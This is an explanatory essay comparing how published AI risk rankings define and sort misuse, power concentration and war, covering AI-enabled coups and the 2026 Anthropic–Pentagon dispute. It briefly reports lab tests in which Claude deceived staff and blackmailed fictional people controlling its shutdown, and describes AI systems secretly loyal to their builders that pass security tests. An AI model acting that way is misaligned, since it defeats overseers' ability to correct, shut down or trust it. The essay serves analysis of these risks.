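# How misuse, power concentration and war overlap in rankings of AI risk

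## What do misuse, power concentration and war mean here, and why rank them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in two broad ways. An AI system might act against the people who run it, or people might use a system that works as intended to do terrible things. Writers on AI risk often divide the second kind of danger into misuse, power concentration and war. Many also rank the three to help decide where limited money and talent should go. But the categories overlap. A government may misuse AI to seize power, and fear of a rival's dominance may start a war. Whether a ranking still makes sense despite this overlap depends first on how the categories are defined.

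### The assumption of obedient AI

Misuse, power concentration and war are easier to compare if we assume *obedient AI*, meaning AI that reliably does what the people who control it want. Researchers call the technical work of achieving this *alignment*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes much the same assumption in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). After a long discussion of AI that goes rogue, he supposes that problem is solved and asks what people would then do with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that takes orders.

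The assumption that AI will be obedient is generous. Amodei also reports that in laboratory tests Anthropic's model, Claude, deceived the company's employees and sometimes blackmailed fictional staff who controlled its shutdown button. Assuming obedience sets aside the danger that AI with its own goals takes over human affairs, so that the remaining dangers can be examined.

Solving alignment would still leave a good deal of risk, because an obedient system carries out a murderous order as reliably as a kind one. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice, says humanity would not be "out of the woods" even then, since people could use aligned AI to concentrate their power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces a similar danger to competition between states. States that do not put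 power first tend to lose influence to those that do, and the contest may end in catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

Obedient AI may also make some dangers from humans worse. A dictator today needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, points out that leaders who replaced their personnel with loyal AI would no longer need human supporters for a coup. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the risks of AI takeover and misuse may move in opposite directions. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.) If people learned that an AI takeover was unrealistic, catastrophic misuse might become more probable. One reason is that would-be dictators who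 fear the AI will turn against them have a motive to hold back, and obedient AI removes that motive.

The assumption does not specify who controls the AI. A company that rents out its AI behind safeguards controls it, but so does a thief who copies the model and runs it without them. A system also counts as obedient if it appears to serve a government but secretly follows the orders of the firm that built it.

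### The three categories

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm. The standard example is a *mass-casualty attack*, in which a person or small group uses AI to kill on a large scale, for instance by engineering a pathogen. Amodei argues that AI matters here because most people who would want to make a plague lack the training, while those able to make one are mostly biologists with careers to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and some skill, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, but it was not able to make a contagious agent. An AI model that could guide an ordinary person through weeks of laboratory work would give people with the motive the ability they lack. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.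 The best objection, which Amodei grants, is that few disturbed people have the patience for a project lasting months. Amodei thinks this offers little protection, because a single motivated person could be enough.

*Power concentration* is the outcome in which a small group gains lasting and unchecked power over everyone else, by force, law or wealth. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a case in which developers train a country's military AI to be loyal to the head of state instead of to the law, and the head of state uses it to stage a coup. That would be a *power grab*, a deliberate and illegitimate seizure of power. There are other routes to power concentration. If AI firms came to supply most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its financial reason to look after its citizens, and control could gradually shift to the firms without a coup. Not every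 power grab leads to power concentration, either. No single institution today, even the strongest government, makes all the important decisions about the future, so a group that captured one would not yet have power over everyone else.

*War* here means chiefly war between great powers, the states with the largest economies and armed forces. AI could lead to war most directly by prompting a *preventive war*, which a state starts now because it expects to be much weaker later. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Russia concluding that AI is about to put the United States permanently ahead, and threatening to attack first. Wars can also begin by mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to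 protect it. Obedient AI would not prevent an episode like that, because people can misread one another even when their machines work well.

Other sources draw the lines differently. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* covers weapons in the hands of "a country, group, or individual", which includes states. Amodei splits misuse into misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power, so a dictator's coup counts as misuse. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, treats both totalitarianism and war as misuse scenarios. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places power concentration under systemic risks, which emerge as AI spreads through economies and political systems, rather than under misuse.

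### What a ranking is for

People rank risks to help decide how to divide scarce money, careers and research time. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, whereas pandemic prevention received about $1 billion a year in philanthropy. 80,000 Hours also estimates that around 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, but that only tens focus directly on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power.

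Political attention may be the scarcest resource of all. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is a loose ranking. A legislature worried about mass-casualty attacks might start with the companies that make DNA to order. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A legislature worried about coups would instead look at who commands military AI. The remedies can also conflict. Restricting the most capable AI to a very small group would make it harder for a terrorist to obtain a pathogen, but it would also give that group more power.

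The 80,000 Hours list is a useful example because it has separate entries for misuse, power concentration and war. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list in January, AI systems that seek power for themselves ranked first, extreme power concentration second, engineered pandemics third, a group of "emerging challenges" fourth and great power conflict fifth. Catastrophic AI misuse has no numbered place, but the website's menu lists it under "emerging priorities", beside topics such as the governance of space. In its misuse entry, however, 80,000 Hours worries most about bioweapons, so a reader could also place misuse third, under engineered pandemics.

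The entries also change over time. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours replaced an older entry on stable totalitarianism with a profile of AI-enabled power grabs, placed near the top, and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. The merger had a sensible reason, since nuclear weapons are a large part of what makes such a war frightening, but it enlarged one entry and removed another without any change in the danger from nuclear weapons.

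### Three meanings of "top risk"

People who call something the top AI risk may mean that it is the most probable, that it would be the worst if it happened, or that extra work on it would do the most good. The same risk need not come first in all three senses.

The likelihood and severity of war can differ widely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three, but the chance of an *existential catastrophe* directly due to war over the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's prospects, through extinction or through a bad state of affairs that nobody can undo. Most wars stay fairly small. Among 95 wars between states in a standard dataset, the median number of battle deaths is 8,000, but a few enormous wars raise the average to 334,000, so no single figure describes how bad a war would be. The one-in-three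 estimate covers great power wars from any cause, such as a conflict over Taiwan, and is not an estimate of wars that AI brings about.

Judging which risk is worst depends on values as well as facts. Suppose one nuclear war kills 99% of people and civilisation recovers, and another kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if the generations that would never exist count too. Power concentration raises the same difficulty, because a permanent dictatorship might kill few people, or even make most people rich, while taking away their say in the future.

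80,000 Hours intends the third meaning. Its list shows where it thinks additional people can do the most good, which it judges by multiplying a problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability. Great power conflict scores lower on neglectedness because thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it, while power concentration scores higher because far fewer people do. The organisation says it is unsure how likely or how severe AI-enabled power grabs would be, so its high ranking of power concentration is not a forecast that dictatorship is likelier than war. Despite the high ranking, 80,000 Hours for now advises most people to keep the problem in mind and not work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire.

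These invented numbers illustrate the difference. Harm is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column is the fall in probability multiplied by the harm.

| Risk | Chance that it happens | Harm if it happens | Fall in that chance from 100 extra workers | Expected harm that those workers avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power war | 30% | 10 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.01 |
| Power concentration | 5% | 80 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.08 |
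| Mass-casualty attack | 8% | 30 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.12 |

War is the most probable of the three risks, and power concentration would do the most harm. Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected harm of 4 for power concentration, 3 for war and 2.4 for the mass-casualty attack. The attack has the lowest expected harm, but it is where another hundred people would help most. These calculations assume that the three are separate events.

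Writers who compare these risks often don't say what they mean by ranking one above another. Amodei writes that misuse for seizing power deserves more worry than misuse for destruction, "likely substantially more so", without saying whether that is because it is more likely, worse or easier to prevent. Surveys have the same weakness. 80,000 Hours quotes researchers who acknowledged that their 2023 survey of AI experts could not show whether a scenario concerned respondents because it was especially disastrous, especially likely, or both.

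### From a pandemic to a war

The following *causal chain*, a sequence of events that ends in catastrophe, is invented.

A cult of a dozen people steals a copy of a capable AI model, uses it to engineer a pathogen, and releases the pathogen in several airports, killing millions. The government of the world's strongest state declares an emergency, closes the borders, and postpones an election. It also takes control of the country's AI companies and uses their systems to track infections and enforce quarantine. Most citizens approve, and at this stage they may well be right.

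The emergency continues after the pandemic ends. The president argues, correctly, that another attack could come at any time, and keeps the powers. AI systems now do much of the work that police officers, soldiers and civil servants used to do, so few people are left whose refusal would matter, and the election never takes place.

The leaders of a rival state watch the other country's lead in AI grow every month, under a ruler whom nobody at home can check. They calculate that within two years they will have to accept whatever terms that ruler offers. They attack the other country's data centres while they still can, it retaliates, and the war becomes nuclear.

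The AI did what its controllers wanted at every step. The cult committed the first crime, and without that crime there might have been no emergency. The president turned a temporary measure into a dictatorship, and without that the rival might have waited. The war killed the most people. Was this catastrophe a case of misuse, power concentration or war?

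## How do published lists of AI risk draw the lines?

Putting the chain of cult attack, dictatorship and nuclear war under one heading requires a *sorting rule*, a way to choose which category a causal chain counts under. The catastrophe counts as misuse if we sort by first cause, because the cult started it, and as war if we sort by final event. Sorting by the actor or the actor's aim gives no single answer, because the cult, the president and the rival state were different actors with different aims. The loosest rule counts a chain under every category it involves, so it would count this one three times.

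Risk lists seldom state their sorting rule outright, but readers can usually infer it from the definitions and examples. Seven prominent lists use quite different rules, mostly for good reason, since the lists serve different purposes.

### The last step or the whole chain

In the late 2010s, people usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is unethical use by a person, most clearly when the person is malicious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. This leads policymakers to remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, even though the chain of causes often runs much further back and offers more places to intervene.

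They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which asks how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example is the First World War. On one disputed reading of its origins, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as designed. Their main AI example concerns nuclear weapons. If AI helped one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the fighting itself involved no AI.

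Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the level of risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently. If so, the cause is largely structural. With an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

The risks this test identifies can also be accidents or misuse. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death an ordinary accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was therefore an accident with structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also grant that an outcome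 such as crisis escalation could be malicious. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, states explicitly that structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse, and warns that the category would have vague boundaries.

### Sorting by cause or by outcome

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) later made structure a category anyway. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* was written for a wide audience, to identify sources of risk that people could do something about. It names four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. Each corresponds to a type of *proximate cause*, or immediate cause of harm. Malicious use is intentional, a race is structural because it comes from the surrounding environment, accidents are unintentional, and the danger from rogue AIs is internal to the technology.

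Hendrycks and colleagues put concentration of power under malicious use, in the same chapter as bioterrorism. They describe an entrenched totalitarian regime as "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. They put war mainly under the AI race, because they think competition pushes states into dangers that none of them wants. They suggest that a military leader might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war.

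The categories trace harms back to different points in the chain of causes. A leader who orders an attack acts as intentionally as a terrorist does, but war is listed under the race because rivalry put pressure on the leader. The same paper predicts that some people who lose their livelihoods to automation may want to retaliate. That is also a response to outside pressure, yet the paper lists it under malicious use. If pressure is enough to move a harm out of malicious use, some terrorism should move too.

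Hendrycks and colleagues admit near the end that their four sources interact "in complex ways". In one example that involves three of the four, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks its AI, and a person with bad intentions gets hold of it.

Martin, in a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts risks by outcome and uses "misuse" for every existential catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions rather than from AI working against its operators. The term therefore includes war and totalitarianism.

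Within that field, a decision tree separates the scenarios, first by whether humans go extinct. If AI-driven war kills them, the catastrophe is *war*. If AI-driven weapons kill them in some other context, it is *decay*, which also includes societies made fragile by automation or misinformation. If humans survive but a stable social order permanently limits what they can become, the catastrophe is *totalitarianism* when that order is plainly horrible. If the order looks tolerable on the surface, the catastrophe belongs to a fourth category, *non-anthropocentric disasters*, which also includes futures that seem pleasant but contain vast animal suffering.

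Extinction from the same pathogen therefore counts as war if an army releases it during a war, and as decay if a terrorist releases it in peacetime. A permanent dictatorship can also be classified in two ways, depending on how unpleasant it looks.

This affects the ranking. Martin built the categories to find the scenarios that most deserve further research, scored them by "initial intuition and judgement", and concluded that war was the biggest threat. Martin rated decay as highly plausible but low to moderate in severity, because most of its scenarios, with the exception of the spread of dangerous weapons, have no obvious path to existential catastrophe. Moving the spread of these weapons into its own category would make decay look less severe and might create a category that rivals war, without any change in the risks themselves.

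### Sorting by aim or by remedy

In his essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei imagines the technology as a country of geniuses and lists five dangers: the country's own intentions, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of rapid change.

The two kinds of misuse differ in aim, but each is also associated with a type of actor. Those who seek destruction are "rogue actors" such as terrorists, and those who seek power are already powerful, such as a dictator or a rogue company. This pairing is natural and will often hold, but a government that used AI to exterminate a minority would be an exception, because it would be a powerful actor with a destructive aim.

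Power concentration also falls under two categories, misuse for seizing power and economic disruption, because Amodei lists "radically concentrating wealth" under the latter. A firm that came to control a country by buying everything in it could belong in either. War has no category of its own. A war of conquest fits under seizing power, but a state that attacks because it fears being conquered wants neither destruction for its own sake nor dominance. The closest category for such an attack is indirect effects, where Amodei asks whether rapid change could be "radically destabilizing".

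Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to choose technical work that an AI developer could do to prevent severe harm, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by what would reduce them. Its four areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It separates misuse from misalignment by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent, because stopping a bad user takes different methods from stopping a bad AI.

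Under this definition, misuse happens only when a user causes harm *against the intent of the developer*. The condition is there because the remedies presuppose a developer who wants to prevent the harm. Such a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor the people who use it, restrict dangerous abilities to vetted customers, and guard the model against theft.

Suppose a president plans a coup and the company that built the army's AI agrees to help. By this definition, the coup is not misuse. It is also not misalignment or a mistake, because the AI does what its developer intended. Nor is it a structural risk, because Shah and colleagues reserve that category for harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented, and a more law-abiding president would not have attempted the coup. The coup therefore falls outside all four areas, as it would if the government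 had built the AI itself.

That gap is reasonable in a paper about what developers can do with technical tools. It would be serious in a list of everything that could go wrong, but Shah and colleagues warn readers that "this is not a categorization". They say their areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of it. They advise applying the remedies from both areas in such cases. Overlap does little harm when a developer is choosing remedies, because the developer can use two at once, but it causes more trouble when someone wants to add up the categories.

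Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. He and Zwetsloot had recommended looking at every risk from a structural perspective, but the DeepMind paper treats structural risks as a separate area and sets them aside. It explains that these risks often need individual solutions, including new norms and institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to provide.

### Two reference works

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a shared scientific account of AI risk that policymakers could use. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts risks by how the harm arises. People may use AI maliciously, AI may malfunction, or widespread use may cause *systemic* harm across society and the economy. The sections on malicious use cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons,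 and those on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy.

The work has no section on war or coups. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the writing group included two researchers from Forethought, which had published a study of AI-enabled coups the year before. Scope may partly explain the omission, since the work covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and a specialised targeting system would fall outside it. India's technology minister nevertheless writes in a foreword that the work reviews "concentration of power".

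Bengio and colleagues say their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. By the same reasoning, leaving out coups is not evidence that they are unlikely. They also point out that European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-designed plague could therefore be a systemic risk under EU law and a case of malicious use in the safety report.

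Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, researchers at MIT and elsewhere, write in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) that the categories in existing classifications generally overlap, and that authors use the same word for different harms. They extracted 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications, then revised an existing scheme that fitted reasonably well until it could hold them all. The revised scheme sorts risks by topic into seven domains and 24 subdomains. On average, the earlier documents covered only eight of the 24 subdomains.

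Each entry goes under the single domain that fits it best, so the seven domains' shares add up to 99% after rounding. The same event can still appear in two domains, because Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its original authors presented it. A military coup, for example, might enter once from a paper about weapons and again from a paper about inequality. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 5% of entries, power centralisation 4%, and competition between developers or states 1%. These shares would make a poor ranking because they measure how often authors list a risk rather than how dangerous it is.

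Some subdomains overlap by definition. One covers people who use AI to develop weapons or cause mass harm, and another covers AI with dangerous capabilities, including weapons development, that malicious people might exploit. A terrorist who used AI to develop a pathogen would fall under both.

The repository's second scheme sorts risks by cause, recording whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the AI's deployment. This helps separate human misdeeds from AI failures, but it barely distinguishes a plague from a coup or an invasion, because in all three humans cause harm on purpose with AI already in use.

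### The same four events under each scheme

Four hypothetical events make the differences easier to see. A lone actor uses AI to make and release a deadly pathogen. A president uses military AI to stage a coup. A state conquers its neighbour with AI-controlled weapons. A state bombs a rival's data centre with ordinary missiles because it fears that the AI inside will soon leave it defenceless. In every case the AI is obedient. The lists don't include these exact events, so the placements below follow from each list's definitions and nearest examples.

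| Scheme and sorting rule | Lone actor's pathogen | President's coup | Conquest of a neighbour | Preventive strike on a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe: last step, plus the situation behind it | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse, structure or both | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: proximate cause | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious use or AI race | AI race |
| Martin: outcome | Decay, if humanity dies out | Totalitarianism, if it leads to permanent rule over most of humanity | War or totalitarianism, if it grows large enough | War, if it ends in extinction |
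| Amodei: aim | Misuse for destruction | Misuse for seizing power | Misuse for seizing power | No clear place; perhaps indirect effects |
| Shah and colleagues: remedy | Misuse | Misuse if the developer objects; otherwise no place | Misuse if the developer objects; otherwise no clear place | Structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues: mechanism of harm | Malicious use | Malicious use by definition, but no section | Malicious use by definition, but no section | No clear place |
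| Slattery and colleagues: topic | Weapons and mass harm, or dangerous capabilities | Power centralisation, or weapons and mass harm | Weapons and mass harm, or power centralisation | Competitive dynamics, loosely |

The pathogen causes the least disagreement. Nearly everyone treats it as deliberate misuse, and it is the standard example in much of this literature. Martin is the exception. Martin's tree includes the pathogen only if it threatens human extinction, so a plague that killed a tenth of humanity and then died out would be excluded.

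The preventive strike is the hardest case to classify, because the attacker fears AI but doesn't use it. A rule based on malicious use of AI therefore doesn't cover the strike, and even the schemes with a category for competition fit it imperfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues define the AI race as pressure to deploy AI unsafely, which doesn't describe a missile attack on a data centre. They do, however, discuss how AI could make the balance of power harder to judge, so that states wrongly expect to gain from war. Slattery and colleagues describe competitive dynamics mainly as a reason for releasing error-prone systems. Someone could also object to calling the strike structural, because one leader could have refused to order it. The reply would have to be that another leader in the same position would probably have given the order.

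Conquest has two plausible places in several schemes. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a race leads to outcomes that are in nobody's interest, but a successful conquest may suit the conqueror very well, so it fits better under malicious use. Yet they discuss autonomous weapons, which let an aggressive state attack without risking its own soldiers, in the chapter on the race. Conquest fits more neatly into Amodei's scheme, although he asks about power over the whole world, and a state that swallows one small neighbour may fall far short of that.

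The coup matters most for comparing published rankings, because authors who all use the word *misuse* disagree about whether it includes a coup. If Hendrycks and colleagues ranked malicious use first, the danger of dictatorship would be part of the reason, whereas a coup with the developer's consent would play no part if Shah and colleagues ranked misuse first. A reader who saw "misuse" at the top of both lists might wrongly think the two groups agreed.

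## When a government misuses AI, is that also a power grab?

A government's misuse of AI is often also a power grab. Suppose a president orders an army of obedient machines to arrest the members of parliament. That single event is both misuse and a power grab. Better evidence about how likely coups are would not help us decide which heading to put it under.

However, some government misuse of AI leaves the balance of power at home largely unchanged. The difference is clearer once we know what stops most would-be dictators today and why obedient AI might not stop them.

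### How obedient AI replaces accomplices

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to carry them out, technicians to keep the electricity running, and officials willing to work for the new ruler. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. Even sympathisers hesitate if they expect others to stay out, because the penalty for joining a failed coup is severe. When Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

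Repression takes labour too. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Amodei argues that this dependence on people restrains today's autocracies, and that AI would let them escape it.

A government can stop needing its soldiers and officials without anyone planning it. An army might buy autonomous drones because they react faster than pilots, and a ministry might give its case files to AI because AI is cheaper than clerks. Eventually the remaining soldiers and clerks could all walk out, and the army would still fight and the ministry would still issue orders. Whether a coup is possible would then depend on whose commands the machines follow.

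Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) describes three routes from there. The first is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems take orders from one leader. A human soldier may have sworn an oath to a constitution, and in many countries must refuse a plainly illegal order. If designers build military AI simply to obey whoever heads the chain of command, that check disappears. The chain of command would look the same, but the person at the top could order a coup and expect the whole army to carry it out.

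The second route is *secret loyalty*. An AI system's builders train it to serve them while it appears to serve the customer. An army, for example, deploys the system after it passes security tests, and the system later acts for its builders. Once AI does much of the work of developing new AI, such a system could also pass its loyalty on to its successors.

The third is *exclusive access*. A few people in a company or government get to use AI far better than anyone else's, perhaps because the developer keeps its best model for itself. The AI could do the work of an enormous expert staff, without the risk that someone resigns or talks to a journalist. The group could use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and win people over, building up their power until they can stage a coup.

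A head of state is best placed to use the first route. The second is mainly open to AI developers or their insiders, so governments may be its victims. Both heads of state and developers could use the third. A company that took over a state using weapons secretly loyal to it would be misusing AI and grabbing power just as much as a head of state would.

Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about how coups work. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that outperforms human experts at tasks such as military planning and cyberattacks, and that armies and governments have come to rely on. The engineers who would have to build the loyal systems could refuse or leak, as soldiers can, but there would be far fewer of them, and they would have to act before the systems were finished.

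The study's remedies address these routes. Auditors can check AI systems for secret loyalties. Governments can buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single one controls them all. Developers can build AI that obeys the law and refuses to help anyone, including a head of state, seize power. But if a private company writes the rules for which of a president's orders the AI refuses, the company has some say over how the state uses force.

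### Who is most likely to do it?

Amodei thinks misuse of AI to seize power probably deserves substantially more worry than misuse for destruction, partly because a terrorist would use only a small part of the "country of geniuses", whereas a state might own all of it. He also expects such a seizure of power to be very hard to undo. He describes drone armies that could follow every citizen around, surveillance that could list people who disagree with the government even if they had never said so, and personal AI companions that could shape someone's opinions over years. A fourth tool is an AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", that would work out how best to use the other three.

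He then ranks the actors he worries about "in order of severity".

| Actor, in Amodei's order | Why he worries | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Chinese Communist Party | It is autocratic, second only to the United States in AI, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state | China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity |
| 2. Democracies competitive in AI | AI needs so few operators that leaders could get around the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding | Those safeguards normally stop armies and spies from turning on citizens |
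| 3. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres | Their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI inside | They do not develop leading models themselves |
| 4. AI companies | They have the models, the data centres, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users | They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do is illegal |

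This order combines access to AI, existing political power and a record of repression, but Amodei does not say how much each should count. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to discuss the danger from AI companies, and readers may reasonably question why he ranks them last, since AI companies could use two of the three routes in the Forethought study.

The Chinese Communist Party is at the top of the list, but the term *power grab* fits it least well, at least at home, because it already holds power that nobody else in China can check and has little left to seize. If it uses AI to find and silence dissidents, that is misuse, and it makes power concentration more durable. Amodei's worry about "wielding or seizing power" covers this case. He adds that such repression doesn't require one country to defeat the rest. Several states with equally good AI could each repress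 their own people indefinitely.

A government can misuse AI to take power it does not have or to keep power it already has, and only the first is a power grab in the strict sense. Power grabs are the main concern in democracies, because leaders there would have to overcome elections, courts and legislatures.

### Four tests that don't quite work

Sorting acts by who commits them does not always separate misuse from power grabs. Under this rule, the most obvious one, terrorists and loners commit misuse, while governments and large companies grab power. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, was a private group, but its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to rule Japan. The cult ran 25 candidates for parliament in 1990, all of whom lost, and by 1994 it had organised itself into ministries that mirrored those of the government it hoped to replace. With a better weapon, it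 might have attempted mass murder and a takeover of the state together.

The rule fails for governments as well. In 1940, Japanese army planes dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo. A government that did the same today with an AI-designed pathogen would clearly be misusing AI. It might be waging a war of conquest, but the pathogen would give its leaders no new power over their own people.

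Sorting by aim, so that misuse means trying to destroy and a power grab means trying to rule, looks more promising but has two problems. The first is that a group can have several aims at once. Aum wanted both to destroy and to rule, and the immediate purpose of its subway attack seems to have been to disrupt a police raid that the cult expected. The second is that power doesn't always go to people who set out to get it. Suppose a government builds a system to read everyone's messages, sincerely intending to catch terrorists, and does catch some. It then loses an election, and its successor uses the system on journalists. Most of the concentration of power happened when the first government built the system, even though that government wasn't seeking power.

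A third possible test is whether the government broke the law, but governments can change the law, or find that it never covered what AI makes possible. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, though only after the Nazis had arrested Communist deputies and filled the building with stormtroopers. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. This is why a power grab is better defined as *illegitimate* than as illegal, although people then have to argue about what is legitimate.

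The last test is to wait and see who ends up with lasting power. It works well for Ningbo, but it misses the 1991 Moscow coup, which was certainly a power grab even though the plotters ended up in prison. It is also useless in advance, when anyone ranking risks needs it. When a president takes emergency control of the country's AI, nobody can be sure that day whether the president will hand it back in six months.

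### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over several of these distinctions in public and then in court. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the military for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department in January to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language.

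Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that some surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He was making an argument about power concentration and rejecting the legality test.

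Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons for a different reason. He wrote that they might be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough and would put troops and civilians at risk. That is mainly a worry about accidents, and it doesn't apply if we assume obedient AI. A month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had raised another concern, that a drone army might leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run it without anyone else's cooperation. This concern grows stronger as the weapons become more reliable. The February statement touches on it only briefly, where it says that autonomous weapons without proper oversight cannot match the judgment of trained troops.

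The Department's case rested on legality and on who has the authority to decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use and called its request simple common sense. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, he said in a statement quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*. On this view, a lawful military use of AI is not misuse, and a supplier should not decide for itself which uses to prohibit.

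Parnell also said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, a contract for "any lawful use" already excludes it, and Anthropic did not need the promise it demanded. But if Amodei is right that the government can legally get much the same result by buying data, the contract would permit most of what worried him. Much of the disagreement over surveillance is therefore about whether existing law is enough to prevent it.

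Hegseth went further and accused Anthropic of a power grab. In a post quoted in The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*, he wrote that the company's true objective was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. The charge is worth taking seriously because nobody elected Anthropic, AI companies are on Amodei's own list of dangerous actors, and the company keeps retraining the model that the military would depend on. Emil Michael, a senior Department official, also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software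 stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

Anthropic's best reply is that the Department could use another supplier. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Department switch. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department within hours. A refusal by one of several suppliers is a weak veto. If a single company had AI that nobody else could match, its refusal would be a strong veto, and Hegseth's argument would be much harder to answer.

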